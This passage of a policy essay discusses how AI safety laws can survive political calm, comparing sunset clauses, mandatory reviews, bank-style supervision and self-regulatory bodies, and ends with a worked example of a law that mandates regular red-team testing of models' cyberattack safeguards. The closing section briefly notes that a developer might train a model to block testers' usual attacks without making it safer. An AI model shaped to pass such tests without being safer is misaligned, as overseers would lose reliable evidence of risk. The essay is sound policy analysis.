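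California's SB 53 is more cautious. From 2027, a state agency recommends updated definitions every year, and these take effect only if the legislature acts. This protects the threshold from being quietly weakened, but the threshold can become outdated as AI changes.

### Allies at home and abroad

Patashnik thinks a law's long-term survival depends most on supportive interest groups. Safety rules seldom create such groups, because the people they protect don't know they are the ones being protected. But even a law with widely spread benefits can last if it creates business for companies that then defend it. In AI, the defenders could be outside testers or the licensed safety officers whom Thomas wants inside each developer.

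*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a system in which customers would also help enforce the rules. Developers would register their most advanced models with the government and confidentially disclose how they had trained and tested them. Businesses that bought an unregistered model would face penalties, much as employers do if they fail to check that someone may legally work. The government could then quickly halt a model's sale by suspending its registration. Once thousands of businesses had built the check into their purchasing, dropping it would involve them as well as developers and officials. However, testers could end up defending profitable tests that no longer find anything.

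Other countries can also help keep safety rules in place, though Basel III shows how weak a commitment without penalties is. The international committee behind it publishes reviews of how closely members follow the standards. In 2014 it judged the European Union's rules "materially non-compliant", and the EU kept its main exceptions anyway. Access to markets is a stronger incentive. Thomas favors a system in which each country would eventually test its own companies' models and accept the others' approvals, as Google has also proposed. A country that weakened its tests would then risk its companies' sales abroad, but the system would offer no protection if all the countries weakened their tests together.

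### Expiry dates and reviews

Romano argues that Congress writes financial laws after a crisis, before anyone understands what went wrong, and that such laws should therefore include sunset clauses, which make them expire after several years unless Congress renews them. Her argument applies even more strongly to AI, where legislators are writing rules for disasters that haven't happened. Underhill and Ayres (2022) note in *Sunsets Are for Suckers* that some people also think sunset clauses make laws easier to pass by helping the parties compromise.

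A sunset clause makes a rule lapse, rather than stay in force, if the legislature does nothing. An ordinary rule with a 1 percent chance of repeal each year, about the rate at which young federal programs end, has an 82 percent chance of lasting twenty years. If the same rule expired every five years and had an 80 percent chance of renewal each time, it would have to survive three votes and would have only a 51 percent chance of being in force in its twentieth year. If one of those votes falls in a calm year, the rule's supporters have to win it when few people care, while the industry has known the date for years.

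American experience suggests that who benefits from a temporary law decides whether it is renewed. Congress let the federal ban on certain assault weapons expire in 2004. Federal support for terrorism insurance began in 2002 as a three-year program, but Congress has extended it repeatedly, with insurers and property owners lobbying for it. Patashnik therefore advises setting short deadlines for programs whose beneficiaries will fight for renewal, and making programs with scattered beneficiaries as permanent as possible. Most AI safety rules have scattered beneficiaries, so by that test they should not expire.

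Research on American states is more favorable to sunsets, but it doesn't measure whether useful safety rules survive. Cicero Institute's *Do Sunset Laws Actually Work?* describes a study of state laws from 1963 to 2022 that tested whether they made government leaner and more efficient. Archbridge Institute's *The economic effects of sunset laws* reports that the best results came where the threat of expiry was credible and renewal was an active choice. A credible threat of expiry also makes a sunset dangerous for a safety rule that still works.

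A mandatory review addresses Romano's concern at lower risk. An independent panel examines the rule every few years and publishes its findings, but the rule stays in force unless legislators change it. Legislators can ignore the panel, so an outdated rule may survive. A compromise is to let technical details, such as a particular test, expire while the duty to test continues. The old test would have to remain valid until officials wrote a new one, or the duty would have no effect.

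### Who should run the rules

Rules need an institution to apply them, and the main proposals differ in how they would hold up during a calm.

Wills wants AI supervision modeled on banking, with officials who have broad access to developers' information and the power to delay or modify a release. In the fullest version of this proposal, a team would work on a single company all year. The Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the largest American banks in 2014. Such a team could notice problems that no written rule anticipated and would see near misses the public never hears about. To keep officials from becoming too close to a company, Wills suggests rotating them at least every five years and making them wait several years before working for a firm they supervised.

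Supervision is the easiest safeguard to weaken without anyone noticing. The examiners who oversaw Silicon Valley Bank had the powers they needed but were slow to use them. Dedicated supervisory teams would work best if they were required to act on the problems they found and had a guaranteed budget.

In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) proposes a self-regulatory body for AI like FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator. Thomas explains that minor changes to FINRA's rules can take effect at once, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Industry fees fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget. Membership in the AI body would be mandatory, so a careful developer would not lose business to a careless one. The body could also pay the salaries that AI engineers expect.

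Thomas first suggested giving each company a seat on the board. In his later version, companies elect a minority of the members, and independent members hold the majority. Only the board could remove a member. He considers this important because presidents can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so a new administration could replace a government regulator's leadership overnight. If the body missed a deadline, the government supervisor could also write the rule itself, which would help during a quiet period as long as the supervisor wanted the rule.

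The Cato Institute doubts that a self-regulatory body for AI would stay independent. In the 1930s the SEC let stock exchanges and brokers mostly govern themselves, but Congress expanded its control in 1975 after self-regulation left gaps. The Constitution also limits how much power Congress can give a private body. A body that can keep a company off the market needs close government oversight, which brings back the delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. Cato instead proposes several specialized bodies, each under an agency that knows the field, such as cybersecurity or biology. One federal center would set the minimum tests, and only the government could impose penalties or block a model.

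Cato's history gives good reason not to expect self-regulation to stay private. It is fairly encouraging about durability, though, because oversight of brokers grew stronger over four decades. Cato acknowledges that under its own plan, companies may look for the most lenient body. American banks have a similar choice between state and federal charters. A common minimum standard would limit the damage only if it were strict.

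Hadfield's second proposal, which she developed with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, relies more on competition. The government would set the outcome, for example that a model must not make it easier to build a biological weapon, and license private regulators to work out how to achieve it. Each developer would choose and pay one of these regulators. Competition between them should encourage better testing methods, but before 2008 the issuers of mortgage securities also chose and paid their rating agencies, which gave top ratings to securities that later failed. The government could revoke a lenient regulator's license, but as Thomas points out, it would have to run its own tests to know which regulators were lenient.

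### Hard to weaken or easy to correct

Every feature that protects a good rule also protects a bad one. Let *q* be the chance that a rule is a mistake and *c* the yearly cost of being stuck with it. Let *d* be the yearly loss from weakening a sound rule, and *e* the chance that politicians would weaken it if they easily could. If an easily changed rule gets corrected whenever it is a mistake, making the rule hard to change is worthwhile when

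(1 − *q*)*ed* > *qc*.

Suppose *e* is 50 percent. A duty to let outsiders test powerful models is unlikely to be a mistake, so let *q* be 10 percent. Protecting the duty makes sense unless keeping a mistaken one would do more than 4.5 times as much harm as losing a sound one. A ban on training models above a certain size is much more likely to be a mistake. If *q* is 70 percent, protecting the ban makes sense only if losing a sound one would do more than about 4.7 times as much harm as keeping a mistaken one. That might be true for catastrophic risks, but people's estimates of the ratio differ by orders of magnitude.

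There is a case for fixing a few basic duties in law, such as testing, reporting and funding, and leaving the methods and numbers to officials. This division is risky, because officials did much of the loosening of bank rules by changing numbers. A law could let officials tighten a number quickly but require a public comparison before they loosen it. That requirement would delay correcting rules that are too strict, so it should apply only to numbers that matter a great deal.

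### A worked example

Imagine a law that covers every company spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, plus any other company that the supervisor designates because of what its models can do. Twice a year, testers chosen by the supervisor make 1,000 attempts to get past each model's safeguards against helping with serious cyberattacks. The law prescribes what follows:

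| Successful attempts out of 1,000 | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | Publish the result |
| 5–19 | Publish the result and submit a repair plan within 30 days |
| 20 or more | Publish the result and suspend the model's hacking-related functions within three days, until it passes a new test |

The supervisor can postpone a suspension once, for 30 days, by publishing a letter explaining why. A levy of 0.1 to 0.3 percent on computing sales pays for the testing. If those sales are $200 billion a year, the levy raises $200 million to $600 million. Businesses may buy only registered models. An independent panel reviews the law every three years while it stays in force.

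Suppose that ten years pass without a disaster. In the third year, developers complain that one group of attacks is obsolete. The testers run the old and new attacks on the same ten models and find that every model that fails the old attacks also fails the new ones, so the supervisor replaces the old attacks. In the sixth year, a new administration wants a smaller program and cuts the levy to its minimum. The testers lose two-thirds of their income but still have $200 million, enough to keep up the tests if they cut other work.

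In the eighth year, 25 attempts succeed against a popular model. The developer warns that a suspension would hurt its customers, and the supervisor grants the 30-day delay. The public can read the letter, and the supervisor cannot extend the delay. Without the law, the developer and supervisor might have agreed in private to wait indefinitely.

The rule would still have weaknesses. More skillful testers would find more flaws, so a rising count might reflect better testing rather than a more dangerous model. A developer might also learn to block the testers' usual attacks without making the model much safer. Congress could still repeal the law in the tenth year, but legislators would have twenty rounds of published results, including the 25 successful attacks, whereas a legislator in 1963 had little more than the low number of bank failures. If the results showed that safeguards had held up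 for years against determined attackers, repeal might be reasonable.
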